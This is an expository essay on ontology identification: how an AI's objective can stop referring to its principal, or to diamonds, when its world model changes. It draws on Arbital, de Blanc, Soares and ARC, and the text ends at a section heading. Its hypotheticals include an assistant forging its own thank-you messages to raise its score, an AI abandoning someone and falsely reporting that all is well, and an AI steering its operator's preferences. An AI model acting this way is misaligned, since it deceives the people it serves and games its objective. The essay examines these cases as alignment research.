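# Ontology identification for the human an AI is meant to serve

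## What does it mean for an AI's objective to point at a person?

Ontology identification is the problem of keeping an AI's objective pointed at the right thing in the world when the AI changes how it describes the world. Alignment researchers have mostly discussed it for objects and materials, and their standard test case is a machine whose only goal is to make diamonds. The problem also arises for an assistant that serves one person, whom researchers call its principal, because something in its objective must refer to that person. If the assistant later describes the world in different terms, that part of the objective may refer to someone else or to nothing.

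The question bears on a proposal called intent alignment. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is intent aligned if it tries to do what the person it works for wants. The definition concerns the system's aims, not its competence. If Ada sends her AI assistant out for fruit and it buys apples because it has wrongly concluded that she likes them best, it still counts as intent aligned, because it was trying to do what she wanted. A system that knew her tastes perfectly but used that knowledge to sell her things would not be intent aligned.

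Intent alignment looks easier to specify than alignment with human values. Nobody has written down what people value precisely enough for a machine to use, but under intent alignment developers need only point the AI at a human, who supplies the wishes and corrects misunderstandings. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (Herd, 2024) recommends a version in which the AI follows its principal's instructions, partly because this avoids having to specify human values in a precise and stable form. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (Herd, 2025) calls instruction-following the de facto main target of current development, and lists among its open questions how the system should identify its principal and what it should do if the principal is missing or dead. The whole proposal assumes that "Ada" in the AI's objective will still refer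 to Ada after the AI has learned far more about the world than it knew at the start.

### World models and what they contain

A world model is the internal model an AI uses to predict what will happen and what its actions will do. People have them too. Someone who hears a key in the front door and puts the kettle on has predicted that a roommate is about to walk in.

A world model's ontology is the set of basic categories and variables it uses to describe the world. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) explains that philosophers use the word in an older sense, for the study of what reality is fundamentally like, while computer scientists use it for the way a particular system represents reality. Alignment researchers use it in the computer scientists' sense. Two maps of the same city can have different ontologies. A subway map has stations and lines, while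 a street map has roads and buildings. A visitor won't find "Line 4" on the street map, though neither map is wrong.

Much of what a world model contains is inferred from data rather than observed. Human eyes and ears register light and vibration, and the mind infers trees, cars and other people from those signals, as Wentworth (2020) stresses in *The Pointers Problem*. A latent variable is a quantity that a model posits to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Temperature is an example, which people posit to explain both why they feel warm and why the mercury rises. A person is another example. Ada's assistant receives emails, a voice on the phone and calendar entries, but it never observes Ada directly. It posits her because a single person explains why these fit together.

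*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski 2021) explains why a model would include a hidden, or latent, variable. Suppose five variables tend to move together. A model can link each of them to every other, which takes ten links, or it can add a hidden sixth variable and link each of the five to that, which takes five. If the second model predicts as well as the first, it is preferable because it is simpler. Everyday talk about depression works like the second model, treating depression as a single condition that causes both low mood and bad sleep. Demski notes that many psychologists think the truth is closer to the first model, in which depression is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another, with no underlying condition. So a latent variable can be useful for prediction even if nothing in the world corresponds to it exactly. This becomes a problem when people care about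 the variable for its own sake, as they do when they want to get rid of depression.

### Utility functions and pointers

The simplest formal way to write down an objective is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A family that scores the beach at 8, the mountains at 6 and staying home at 3 has written a small one. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent weights each score by its probability and takes the action with the highest total:

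EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here a is an action, s is a possible state of the world as the model describes it, P(s | a) is the probability the model assigns to that state if the agent takes the action, and U(s) is the state's score. U scores states in the model's own terms because the agent has no other description of the world to score. Few AI systems contain such a function as a separate component. Pärnpuu uses the language of utility anyway, as an abstraction that covers many designs, and this language shows exactly where an objective depends on a model.

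Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers avoiding the difficulty by scoring the agent's raw inputs, which keep their format however much the model changes, but finds this unsatisfactory. An agent's builders care about what it does to its surroundings. Its inputs are only a proxy for that, and the agent may learn to manipulate them. If Ada's assistant were scored on the number of thank-you messages from her account, it could do very well by writing them itself.

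The objective therefore has to refer to something beyond the inputs. The part that does this is the pointer. For example, the address "Ada, Apartment 4" on an envelope is a pointer to Ada. A mail carrier can use it to deliver her letter without knowing anything about her opinions or preferences. Demski applies the same idea to AI with the term "compressed pointer", which means a small amount of information that directs a system to cooperate with humans before it has a full account of what they want.

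An objective can also be easy to understand but refer to nothing that exists. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts, if there are no ghosts. Pärnpuu gives a simpler example, a system whose goal is to find somebody's sister when that person has no sister.

Wentworth asks which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in a given model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth poses this general question about a human's model and an AI's, but it applies equally well to a single AI's earlier and later models.

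### Ada's assistant changes its model

At first the assistant models Ada as one object, "the operator", with one attribute, "what she wants". Its utility function depends on that attribute. Say she asks it to answer a letter from her landlord. The assistant estimates a 70% chance that a reply sent straight away would say what the operator wants, and a 95% chance if it checks with her first. A reply that matches the attribute scores 1, any other reply scores 0, and interrupting her subtracts 0.05. The expected score is 0.70 for sending straight away and 0.90 for checking first, so the assistant checks with her.

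Over the following months the assistant learns a better model, which tracks bodies, accounts, conversations and neural processes. It can predict that a message from Ada's account late on a Saturday probably came from her brother, who borrows her phone, and that she agrees to meetings when she is tired and cancels them the next morning. The old model could not have predicted either. But "the operator" and "what she wants" are no longer basic items in the new model. Instead, it contains words typed in an account, a body that sleeps badly, and brain processes that favor one choice on Saturday and another on Sunday.

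Ada hasn't changed, but the assistant's model of the world has. To compare two replies to the landlord, the assistant has to calculate U(s), but s is now a list of bodies, accounts, conversations and neural processes with no entry under "operator", so U(s) is undefined. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, in which an objective defined in an old ontology is no longer well defined in the new one, and the agent has to resolve the problem before it can plan toward its goal.

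People go through something similar. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who helps the poor because she follows the Bible, and who then loses her faith. She may well keep helping the poor, but she would then have to base that goal on something else, because its original basis is no longer part of her view of the world.

A spreadsheet formula that refers to a deleted column returns an error, and an assistant that stopped and reported the equivalent would be little more than a nuisance. A formula that switches to the neighboring column without warning is more worrying. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, followed the same logic in a rough typology of ontological crises from 2011, which Pärnpuu reproduces. Armstrong ranks an AI that can no longer make sense of the world at all as posing no danger. He ranks an AI whose utility function has picked up a lot of noise as the most dangerous,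 because its overseers would find the change difficult to detect.

### Refinement and replacement

Changes of ontology differ in how much of the old description they preserve. In a refinement, the new model divides old categories into finer ones. Pärnpuu gives the example of water, which one can describe as a collection of molecules or, in finer detail, as hydrogen and oxygen atoms in groups of three. Anyone who cared about a glass of water under the first description can still identify it under the second.

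Even a small change of this kind can leave the agent's goal open to interpretation. De Blanc imagines an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four places. It then discovers that there are five. Intuitively, it should still go to the right-hand end, but De Blanc allows that one could, with some stretching, argue for stopping a step short because the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

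In a replacement, the old basic categories do not appear in the new model. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep some region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer fundamental or even clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not include them. In that case, the agent cannot look for the finer parts of its atoms, because the new model has no atoms.

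Ada's case could be a refinement or a replacement. It would be a refinement if the new model still grouped her body, accounts and neural processes under one concept that matched the old "operator", though it would remain unclear which of those parts the objective should follow. It would be a replacement if the model had no such concept and predicted everything it needed directly from the accounts and neural processes. Refinement initially seems more likely, because the concept "Ada" helps predict many things with little computation. A doctor who studies neurology still greets patients by name. But an AI can keep a concept for making predictions without its objective staying connected to that concept. The new model might contain all the relevant information about Ada while the objective still referred to an entry that no longer existed.

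### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

Two separate gaps in our knowledge prevent us from writing a pointer at the start that anticipates the new model.

The first is the unknown substrate, meaning that we may not know what the target ultimately consists of. This doesn't necessarily make the objective unusable. People measured temperature long before physicists explained it as molecular motion, and their thermometers still worked afterward. But that was lucky, because the new theory included one quantity that behaved almost exactly as temperature had, and we can't be sure the same will happen for a person. Ada might be a living body, a pattern of brain activity, or a history of memories and commitments that her brain currently carries. In ordinary life these go together, so she never has to choose between them. A programmer who writes one of them into an objective chooses for her,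 possibly based on science that will look crude in fifty years.

The second gap is that we may not know how the AI represents the target. Even if philosophers and biologists settled what Ada is, an engineer would still have to find which numbers inside a particular machine represent her. De Blanc observes that programmers who specify a utility function by hand need an ontology they can understand. They typically have one if they designed it themselves, but may not if the agent learned it from experience. Pärnpuu gives the example of a system that might be so good at producing diamonds that we would naturally credit it with some category of "diamond", even though nobody could say where in its ones and zeros that category was.

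Closing one gap does not close the other. An engineer might find a stable cluster of activity that responds whenever Ada comes up and still not know whether it tracks the woman, her account or her manner of writing. The two gaps are also likely to cause trouble at different times. We would revise our view of what persons consist of only after a scientific discovery, or at least a change of mind about metaphysics, but the assistant could reorganize its model just because the new layout takes less computing power. A pointer to the old location would then miss Ada, even though the assistant had learned nothing new about her or anything else.

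## Why is even a diamond hard to specify, and what changes when the target is a person?

Researchers use diamond as a test case because it is about as easy to define as anything in the physical world. Chemists agree on which lumps of carbon are diamond, so the test avoids disagreements about what makes a good life. If even a goal about diamond can stop referring to diamond when an AI's world model changes, then the complexity of human values is only part of what makes alignment difficult.

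### The diamond maximizer

In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky poses the problem of describing a program that, given unlimited computing power, would create about as much diamond as is physically possible. The article appeared on Arbital, his website for explaining problems in AI safety.

The article defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons. An atom counts as diamond while it shares covalent bonds with exactly four other carbon atoms. The score of a whole history of the universe, h, is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this state:

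U(h) = Σᵢ τᵢ(h)

Here τᵢ(h) is the time that atom i spends bonded to exactly four others. A thousand atoms that stay in a diamond for three years add 3,000 atom-years to the score.

A program on a real computer would also have to model itself as part of the world, so that it doesn't drop an anvil on its own processor, and deal with other agents that can predict what it will do. Yudkowsky removes these problems in a simplified version, the unreflective diamond maximizer, which runs on a computer separate from the world it acts on and meets no other agents like itself. He thinks the main difficulty left is probably ontology identification.

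### Why AIXI has no place to look for diamonds

AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the standard mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. Nobody could build it, but Yudkowsky (2015) compares it to a perfect rolling sphere in physics, an unrealistic case that one has to understand before the more complicated ones.

Pärnpuu describes AIXI as working in cycles. In each cycle it receives an observation, such as a webcam image, and a reward, both as numbers. It compares these with the predictions of every computer program that could be generating them in response to its actions. Each program is one hypothesis about the environment. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each additional bit halves the weight, and programs that predict badly lose weight relative to those that predict well. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected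 reward according to the programs that have predicted best.

To turn AIXI into a diamond maximizer, a programmer would have to replace its reward with the amount of diamond in the world. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why there is no general way to do this. The programmer understands the output of each program AIXI considers, because it is a prediction of what AIXI's webcam will send, but the program's internal workings could be almost anything. The programmer's position is like that of someone with thousands of weather forecasters who each keep notes in a private shorthand. That person could check every forecast against the next day's weather without knowing which symbol meant "cloud", or whether a given forecaster had such a symbol.

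In an extreme example from Arbital, one accurate program might simulate an entire universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves and has some reason to predict AIXI's webcam images. To find out how much diamond there is around AIXI, the utility function would have to locate that civilization in the simulation and decode its thoughts, which might not include an estimate. A variant called AIXI-tl considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. That makes the list finite, but the programs are just as hard to read.

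If AIXI were rewarded for webcam images of diamonds, it could build a machine that holds pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam. This is an example of the problem de Blanc saw with scoring inputs.

### A universe made only of atoms

Yudkowsky next considers an agent that Arbital calls AIXI-atomic, which is restricted to hypotheses its programmers can read. The programmers know physics roughly as it stood in 1900, and every hypothesis describes a universe of classical atoms in a fixed format. Each atom has a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. To measure diamond, the utility function counts the atoms of type 6 whose list contains exactly four other atoms of type 6.

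The thought experiment needs two patches. Classical physics predicts that hot objects should give off unlimited energy at short wavelengths, which they don't, so Arbital assumes some ad hoc rules that fit everything the programmers have observed so far. A list of atoms also doesn't show where the agent is or what it sees. AIXI-atomic therefore comes with a fixed rule for working out what its webcam would record in each universe. It can then calculate the expected amount of diamond for any action a:

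E[D | a] = Σₕ P(h) × D(h, a)

P(h) is the probability of the atomic universe h, given what the webcam has shown, and D(h, a) is the number of carbon atoms that would be in diamonds in that universe after action a. AIXI-atomic takes the action with the highest total.

This might work if our universe consisted of classical atoms. But the webcam will eventually record experiments that reveal nuclei and quantum effects, and none of AIXI-atomic's hypotheses contains a proton or a quantum field. Since the agent cannot conclude that atoms have parts, it looks for the simplest atomic universe that would produce these images. An atomic universe can contain a computer that simulates quantum physics, so the agent comes to believe that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating a quantum universe and sending the results to its webcam.

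The giant computer hypothesis sounds absurd, but AIXI-atomic's alternatives are worse. A hypothesis that treats each strange result as a separate exception needs extra bits for every new experiment. The giant computer takes many bits to describe, but it only has to be described once to predict all the experiments.

AIXI-atomic then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains the giant computer. Arbital notes that the resulting behavior is not obvious. We have no reason to expect the agent to make diamonds in our own universe, which it regards as a simulation.

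Arbital describes AIXI-atomic as caring only about fundamental carbon, meaning carbon atoms that are not made of anything smaller. The description is exact. To see why, take a different agent that does believe in quantum universes, but whose utility function finds no objects of type 6 in them and gives them all the same score, c. The expected utility of an action is then:

EU(a) = P(quantum) × c + P(atomic) × E[D | atomic, a]

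The agent's actions don't change the probability that the universe is quantum, so the first term is the same for every action and only the second can affect the choice. If the agent is 99.9999% sure that the universe is quantum, a factory that would make a billion tons of diamond in the quantum universe still adds nothing to its score. An action that would make a single gram in an atomic universe adds a millionth of a gram, so the agent prefers it. AIXI-atomic, which gives quantum universes a probability of zero, would rank the two actions in the same order. An agent that believes in a universe but is indifferent to everything in it behaves the same as one that gives that universe a probability of zero.

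Training the system on examples does not necessarily avoid this problem. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines programmers who label outcomes by how much diamond they contain but use a hard-coded tool to find the atoms in the system's world model. When the system switches to a model with protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool finds no atoms. The system becomes indifferent between all the outcomes it considers likely, so its decisions depend on the tiny probability that fundamental carbon exists somewhere.

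Programmers today could write quantum mechanics into the format, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something else may underlie them. Arbital recommends designs that don't assume we already know the universe's fundamental ontology, or at least a prominent warning if a design does.

### Utility rebinding

A chemist who learned about protons would conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons and go back to work, without worrying about hidden atomic universes. Yudkowsky uses the term "utility rebinding" for getting an AI to do the same, which means redefining the terms of its objective so that they refer to the right things when its model changes. For diamond, "object of type 6" would become "nucleus with six protons", and "bonded" would become "sharing electrons".

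Philosophers of science call such connections bridge laws. A bridge law states that something belongs to a category in the old theory exactly when it belongs to some category in the new one. Pärnpuu cites the molecular theory of heat as a case where this works well, and argues that a change of ontology is fairly easy to handle if a bridge law is available. The hard part is to specify in advance how an AI should find the right bridge laws for a theory its programmers have never seen. De Blanc had proposed a method for translating objectives between simple models, but Yudkowsky did not think anyone had even a candidate formula for common-sense rebinding in general.

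Rebinding can also raise questions that the old model couldn't express. Carbon-14 has six protons, like ordinary carbon, but two extra neutrons. It forms the same chemical bonds and is heavier. Should a diamond maximizer count it? People could decide by asking what they want the diamonds for, but the maximizer has no purpose beyond maximizing diamonds. The definition in *Diamond maximizer* includes carbon-14 because it allows any number of neutrons. Yudkowsky could write that clause only because he already knew about neutrons, and AIXI-atomic's programmers didn't.

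Arbital predicts that an AI will lose its target by reorganizing its model to save computation, as Ada's assistant might, long before it discovers new physics. No realistic system could track every atom, so it would need what Yudkowsky calls a multi-level map, in which an airplane has wings for aerodynamics and is made of atoms only for chemistry. Suppose a diamond-making AI at first stores a gem atom by atom, with each carbon atom recorded as an object of type 6 with four neighbors. It then finds that a single entry, "diamond crystal, three millimeters across", gives the same predictions and takes far less memory. The AI's model of diamonds has improved, but its goal no longer refers to them, because the utility function still searches for objects of type 6 with four neighbors. It finds none and gives the gem a score of zero.

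### Is the diamond a misleading example?

One commenter on the Arbital article thinks these difficulties come from writing definitions by hand, which nobody would do in practice. On this view, an AI would learn what a "programmer" is from experience, and could repeat the same learning process under a new physical theory. The commenter thinks it more likely that the AI's beliefs about what the word refers to would change along with its beliefs about physics. The commenter later called the problem "an artifact of the toy example", because diamond seems so easy to define that people are tempted to try.

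Soares considered a similar idea in 2015. An AI that can infer a model of the world from its data could perhaps also infer what its programmers were labeling, and reinterpret the old labels whenever its model improves. He found this promising but thought it needed new ideas before anyone could make it precise. The commenter seems right about hand-written definitions. That leaves the narrower problem of making the objective follow the learned concept when the concept changes.

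*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes a scenario in which training does connect the two. The AI first learns about the world from a large body of data, including plenty about diamonds, and then learns to control a robot by imitating people. Next, the developers reward it for approaching diamonds. They also swap the diamonds for other objects and penalize it for approaching those, so that it doesn't just learn to seek shiny things. Each reward strengthens the internal processes that led to the behavior, and in this scenario those processes use the AI's own concept of a diamond. Because its decisions keep relying on that concept, further training tends to preserve it. The AI ends up steering toward typical diamonds without anyone having to define a diamond or decide which impurities to allow.

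The proposal aims only for an AI that makes a lot of diamonds, and it describes a true maximizer as extremely hard to build. In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a critic objects that the original problem was never to build an AI that makes a little diamond. The proposal's author replies there that the proposal did not claim to solve that problem. The difference between making many diamonds and maximizing them matters because a maximizer searches for whatever scores highest under its concept of diamond, however strange, while a less extreme agent can mostly stay with typical cases.

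The proposal also lists ontological shifts among its open questions. The AI might at first believe that it is a single robot and later discover that it runs on a server farm. It is unclear what its desire to be near diamonds would then become.

### From a diamond to Ada

A learned concept of a typical Ada may not be enough, even though Ada doesn't want her assistant to maximize anything. Soares describes a similar design, which he calls a "do what I mean" architecture. The developers mark one part of the AI's world model as the "model of the operator", write rules for extracting her preferences from it, and have the AI rate outcomes by those preferences. The mark has to stay in the right place as the AI's model of the operator changes from a simple reward function to "a fuzzy, ever-changing part of reality" made of cells, atoms and quantum fields.

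| | Diamond | Ada |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI has to find | Any example of a kind | One particular individual |
| Definition | Carbon atoms bonded to exactly four others | None that people agree on |
| Does a close match count? | Yes, if it has the same structure | No, a lookalike is someone else |
| Change over time | Very little | She ages, learns and changes her mind |
| Questions | Cannot answer any | Can answer, though a question may influence her |
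| Causal relation to the AI | None in particular | She set up the assistant, writes to it and can correct it |
| Result of a mistake | The AI makes the wrong material | The AI serves the wrong person |

A typical example of diamond is diamond, but the person who best matches an assistant's concept of its user, Ada, may be someone else. After a sleepless night, Ada might resemble her usual self less than a good impersonator would. An assistant that looked for the best match could then end up taking orders from the impersonator.

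Ada's history distinguishes her from a lookalike. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI that models the world as constantly changing fields and has no concept of a chair. Someone asks it whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. If nothing has happened to the chair, the AI should say yes, even though its model contains no such object. If somebody has swapped the chair for an identical one, it would be plainly wrong to say that the same chair has been there all along. The original chair looks the same because chairs don't change much in a minute, while the replacement looks the same because somebody picked it to match. ARC applies the same test to people, to tell someone who has lived through an ordinary day from a doppelganger who has taken their place.

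Ada's causal relation to the assistant is another clue. She set it up, and her messages cause some of its inputs. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might be able to identify its programmers as the agents who caused its code to exist. But too many people have a causal relation to the assistant for this to identify Ada on its own. Her brother also causes messages to arrive, and the engineers who wrote the software had more influence on the assistant than Ada ever will.

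Her biggest advantage over a diamond as a target is that she can answer questions. If the assistant cannot tell whether "what she wants" includes a message she wrote half asleep, it can ask her in the morning. But her answers are only as reliable as her information. Soares describes an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The AI could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the savings on the operator. An operator who trusted the report might well prefer the second option, but would be horrified to learn the truth.

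Questions can also change the person who answers them. An AI that rates outcomes by its operator's preferences can get high ratings by steering her toward preferences that are easy to satisfy. Soares points out that we can't solve this by forbidding the AI to affect her, because every question affects her in some way. A diamond maximizer can't raise its ratings this way, because nothing it does to a diamond will change the definition of diamond.

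### What counts as a person

People sometimes have trouble with rebinding too. The Greek philosopher Democritus wrote that sweetness, bitterness and color exist only by convention, and that only atoms and the void are real. Arbital suggests that someone who despairs at this, and wonders where it leaves room for love or even for people, is in a similar position to AIXI-atomic. Our feelings about people respond to the way our minds naturally represent them, and a description of atoms doesn't trigger those feelings. The person concludes that nothing matters, but they may just not recognize what matters under its new description.

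Most of us still care about people after learning that their brains are made of parts, but it is harder to say which parts matter. Arbital's example is the chimpanzee. Someone who has only met humans and rocks can easily sort everything into persons and non-persons. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, with smaller frontal cortexes. They can plan and feel empathy, but they don't have language in which one clause fits inside another. Even if we agreed on all these facts, we would still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees.

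An AI that redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities decides for us who counts as a person, whether or not anyone meant it to. A definition that requires empathy and planning may include chimpanzees, while one that requires complex language excludes both chimpanzees and newborn babies. Whether a diamond can be made of carbon-14 is the same kind of question, but few people would mind if a machine got it wrong.

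Ada is a person under any sensible definition, so her assistant doesn't have to decide whether chimpanzees are people. It still has to decide what makes someone the same person as before. If Ada has a stroke that changes her personality, an assistant that defines her by her body would carry on as usual, while one that defines her by her character might treat her as a stranger. Even an exact neuroscientific description of what the stroke did would not settle whose instructions the assistant should follow.

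This complicates the idea that we can point at a human without first encoding human values. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the difficulty that if drawing a concept's boundary correctly takes some understanding of our values, an AI that learns the concept from a few examples has to get that understanding from somewhere. The discussion there also includes the more hopeful observation that people pick up one another's concepts from very few examples and can often tell when someone else has understood.

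### Asking the programmers

An AI that is unsure what a term means can ask its programmers only if it can identify them. A diamond maximizer might need to ask whether carbon-14 counts, but "programmer" is also a term in its old ontology. Suppose the programmers described themselves to the AI as arrangements of carbon atoms, and its new model of physics contains only quantum fields. The AI can then no longer identify diamonds or its programmers. It can't solve this by asking what "programmer" means now, because it would first have to identify a programmer to ask.

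Ada's assistant could run into this in a few steps. When "what she wants" becomes unclear, the assistant should ask the operator. The new model has no entry for "the operator", so the assistant should ask the engineers who installed it, but its description of them also dates from the old model. Adding a supervisor for the engineers would only give the assistant another person to identify.

We could try to stop the regress by defining the programmer through the AI's inputs, for example as whoever types at a certain terminal. That definition would survive any discovery in physics, but it has the same weakness as a reward for pictures of diamonds, since the AI could type the answers itself or get someone else to do it. It would also stop working if someone replaced the terminal. If we define the programmers as people in the world, the AI can recognize them at a new terminal, but it has to identify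 them again when its model of the world changes. Arbital concludes that a design that relies on asking the programmers depends on one of these definitions and should list it as an assumption.

Asking also requires the AI to notice that something is unclear, and AIXI-atomic never would. All its hypotheses contain atoms, so "carbon" always has a definite meaning for it, even when it believes in the giant computer. An instruction to ask about unclear terms would therefore never take effect.

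An AI that does notice may still ask about the wrong things. Soares imagines a system that has learned from labeled examples that happy people are good. It spends its first week asking whether wind patterns matter and its second asking about elevation. It asks whether the people need brains only long after its programmers have lost interest.

### When a rough pointer is enough

The regress is fatal when one change to the AI's model breaks both the term in question and the term for whoever could explain it, and nobody outside the AI notices in time to step in. It is also fatal if the AI asks something it controls, because the answer will then be whatever suits its current goal.

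The pointer can be quite crude if the AI uses it only to deliver a question. It then has to reach the right person just once, under fairly normal conditions, so an old phone number will do if the person who picks up can pass on the new one. By contrast, a pointer that serves as the AI's goal has to hold up even when the AI searches for strange ways to satisfy it.

Suppose the assistant's new model contains three candidates for "the operator": the body that lives in Apartment 4, the account, and a set of neural processes. On a Tuesday morning, the assistant asks on Ada's screen whether it should act on messages sent from her phone while her brother has it. Ada is at home with her phone in her hand, so all three candidates lead to her, and the assistant doesn't need to know which is the real operator to get an answer from her. Late on a Saturday, when her brother has the phone, the account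 leads to him and the other two lead to her. The assistant should then wait until morning or call the apartment. It can do this only if it has noticed that the candidates lead to different people and the decision can wait.

ARC makes a more general case for rough pointers. When things are going well, it is obvious whether people are alive and healthy. By the time this is unclear, something has already gone wrong, so an AI that keeps its principal well away from borderline cases doesn't need to know how to resolve them. Ada could then leave the hard questions about what she is and what she wants to her future self. She would only have to judge whether tomorrow's Ada has had a normal day and is someone she trusts to decide. Tomorrow's Ada can make the same judgment about the day after. ARC admits that small errors could add up over many steps, but points out that people take the same risk when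 they make ordinary choices about how to live.

The plan relies on an AI that answers questions about Ada's situation honestly, and by 2021 ARC had found counterexamples to every method it knew for training one. Even an honest AI might miss subtle manipulation. ARC's example is a ten-second advertisement, chosen so skillfully that the viewer decides five years later to devote their life to making paperclips. No single day would look abnormal, so each day's Ada would approve of the next day's Ada.

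The developers can also keep the regress from starting. If they can read each change to the AI's model before it takes effect, or if routine changes don't affect the part that represents people, they can repair the pointer themselves. Yudkowsky therefore counted ontology identification among the problems "more likely to be averted in practice", at least for systems that run on known algorithms and don't rewrite themselves. Such repairs become harder as models grow larger and change faster than people can read them.

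Even if the question reaches Ada, she will answer in her own words. She might write, "Ignore my brother, and don't hold me to anything I say after midnight." The assistant's new model has no entry for "my brother" or "me", so the assistant still has to work out what her answer refers to.

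## Can an objective be translated from an old model to a new one?

Ada's assistant used to score outcomes by whether "the operator" got "what she wants", but its new model contains neither term. Its developers could instead define the objective over the assistant's inputs. They could let the assistant predict with the new model but keep evaluating outcomes with the old one. Or they could try to construct an ontology translation, a map from the states of one model to the states of another, and use it to restate the objective in the new model's terms.

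### Scoring the inputs

An objective defined over inputs never needs translating. AIXI has this kind of objective, and de Blanc notes that people and other animals partly do too. The drawback is that the agent may learn to control its inputs, as Ada's assistant would if it wrote its own thank-you messages. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study when a system that learns from rewards has an incentive to tamper with them, and describe design principles that remove the incentive for two types of tampering. But even a system that never tampers would still pursue certain inputs, and people often care about things they will never observe. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa, though she will probably never see the result.

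*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* proposes a compromise in which the reward depends on a state of the environment that the agent can't see but could estimate by experiment. In its example, a machine's goal is to have paperclips inside a closed box. The machine shapes scrap metal with levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look in, but doing so sets off the machinery and ruins the paperclips, so it looks only occasionally. The proposal defines each state by what the agent would observe after any series of actions, so the reward function applies in every ontology without translation. The drawback is that two states must get the same reward if no experiment could tell them apart.

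### Evaluating in the old ontology

The second option separates prediction from evaluation. The assistant predicts what will happen using a model of bodies, accounts and neural processes, but scores the results only in terms of "the operator" and "what she wants". People seem to do something similar. A father who studies pharmacology still thinks of his daughter as his daughter, and thinks about receptors and doses only when she needs medicine. He never has to decide which movements of molecules amount to her being happy. This option appeals to developers because the objective stays exactly as they wrote it.

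Translation is difficult because the old model has to get its information from the new one. The simplest link is through the inputs. For each action, the new model predicts which messages will arrive, and the old model infers from them whether the operator is pleased. Suppose the old model infers a 95% chance that she is pleased from a thank-you message and a 5% chance from a complaint. If the assistant does its work properly, the new model predicts an 80% chance of thanks and a 20% chance of a complaint, so the expected score is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. Under the new model, though, the assistant could also send a thank-you message from Ada's account. This plan scores 0.95 because the old model has no concept of a forged message. The objective is again a function of the inputs, even though it still mentions the operator.

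The old ontology also cannot represent distinctions that its designers never drew. When Ada's brother, Ben, has her phone, the old model can represent the operator as pleased or displeased, but not as the wrong person. Developers could add a rule that the assistant may adopt an objective in the new ontology once that objective agrees with the old one on every question of value. But the old objective is wrong about Ben, so a new objective that agreed with it would be wrong about him too.

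Developers could specify which old state each new state corresponds to, instead of linking the models through inputs. The old utility function could then score the new states directly, which amounts to translating it.

### De Blanc's method

In 2011, de Blanc proposed a method for finding such a translation. A programmer writes one ontology by hand and specifies a utility function for it, and a fixed procedure then translates that function to other ontologies. If the programmer can list the possible ontologies in advance, the procedure can run before anyone turns the agent on.

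The method applies to finite state models, whose states are hidden from the agent. At each step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces an observation. Both the move and the observation can be random.

A model with n hidden states, m actions and s possible observations consists of matrices of probabilities. Each action x has an n × n transition matrix Tˣ, in which the column for a state lists the probabilities of moving from that state to each of the n states. The model also has one s × n output matrix A, in which the column for a state lists the probabilities of the observations it produces. De Blanc assumes that both models have the same actions and observations, so they can differ only in their hidden states and probabilities.

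Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The translation φ takes each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over the states of O₀. It is a matrix with a row for each old state and a column for each new one. A column of (0.7, 0.3) means that the new state corresponds to the first old state with a probability of 70% and to the second with a probability of 30%. The utility of a new state j is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

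U₁(j) = Σᵢ U₀(i) × φᵢⱼ

De Blanc sets three conditions for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match each state with its counterpart. If their structures are nearly the same, φ should come close to such a match. He defends the last condition by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so we can expect them to resemble it and therefore each other.

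To choose φ, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old model to the new one. Despite the notation, it doesn't have to be an exact inverse. Together the maps should let each model simulate the other, a relation called bisimulation in computer science. Translating a state of the new model into the old one, applying an action there and translating the result back should give the same prediction as applying the action in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and corresponding states should produce the same observations.

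The maps will rarely achieve this perfectly, so the method needs to measure how far off they are. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares a true distribution p with an approximation q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero if p and q are identical and grows as q gives less probability to things that p says will happen. If p is a fair coin and q says it lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.51. If q gives a probability of zero to something that can happen, it is infinite. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. He then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize this total:

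Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The terms in square brackets compare what the models predict after each action, and the last two terms compare their observations. The observation terms follow the paper's text rather than its displayed formula, because the formula multiplies matrices with incompatible dimensions.

### A corridor with one more cell

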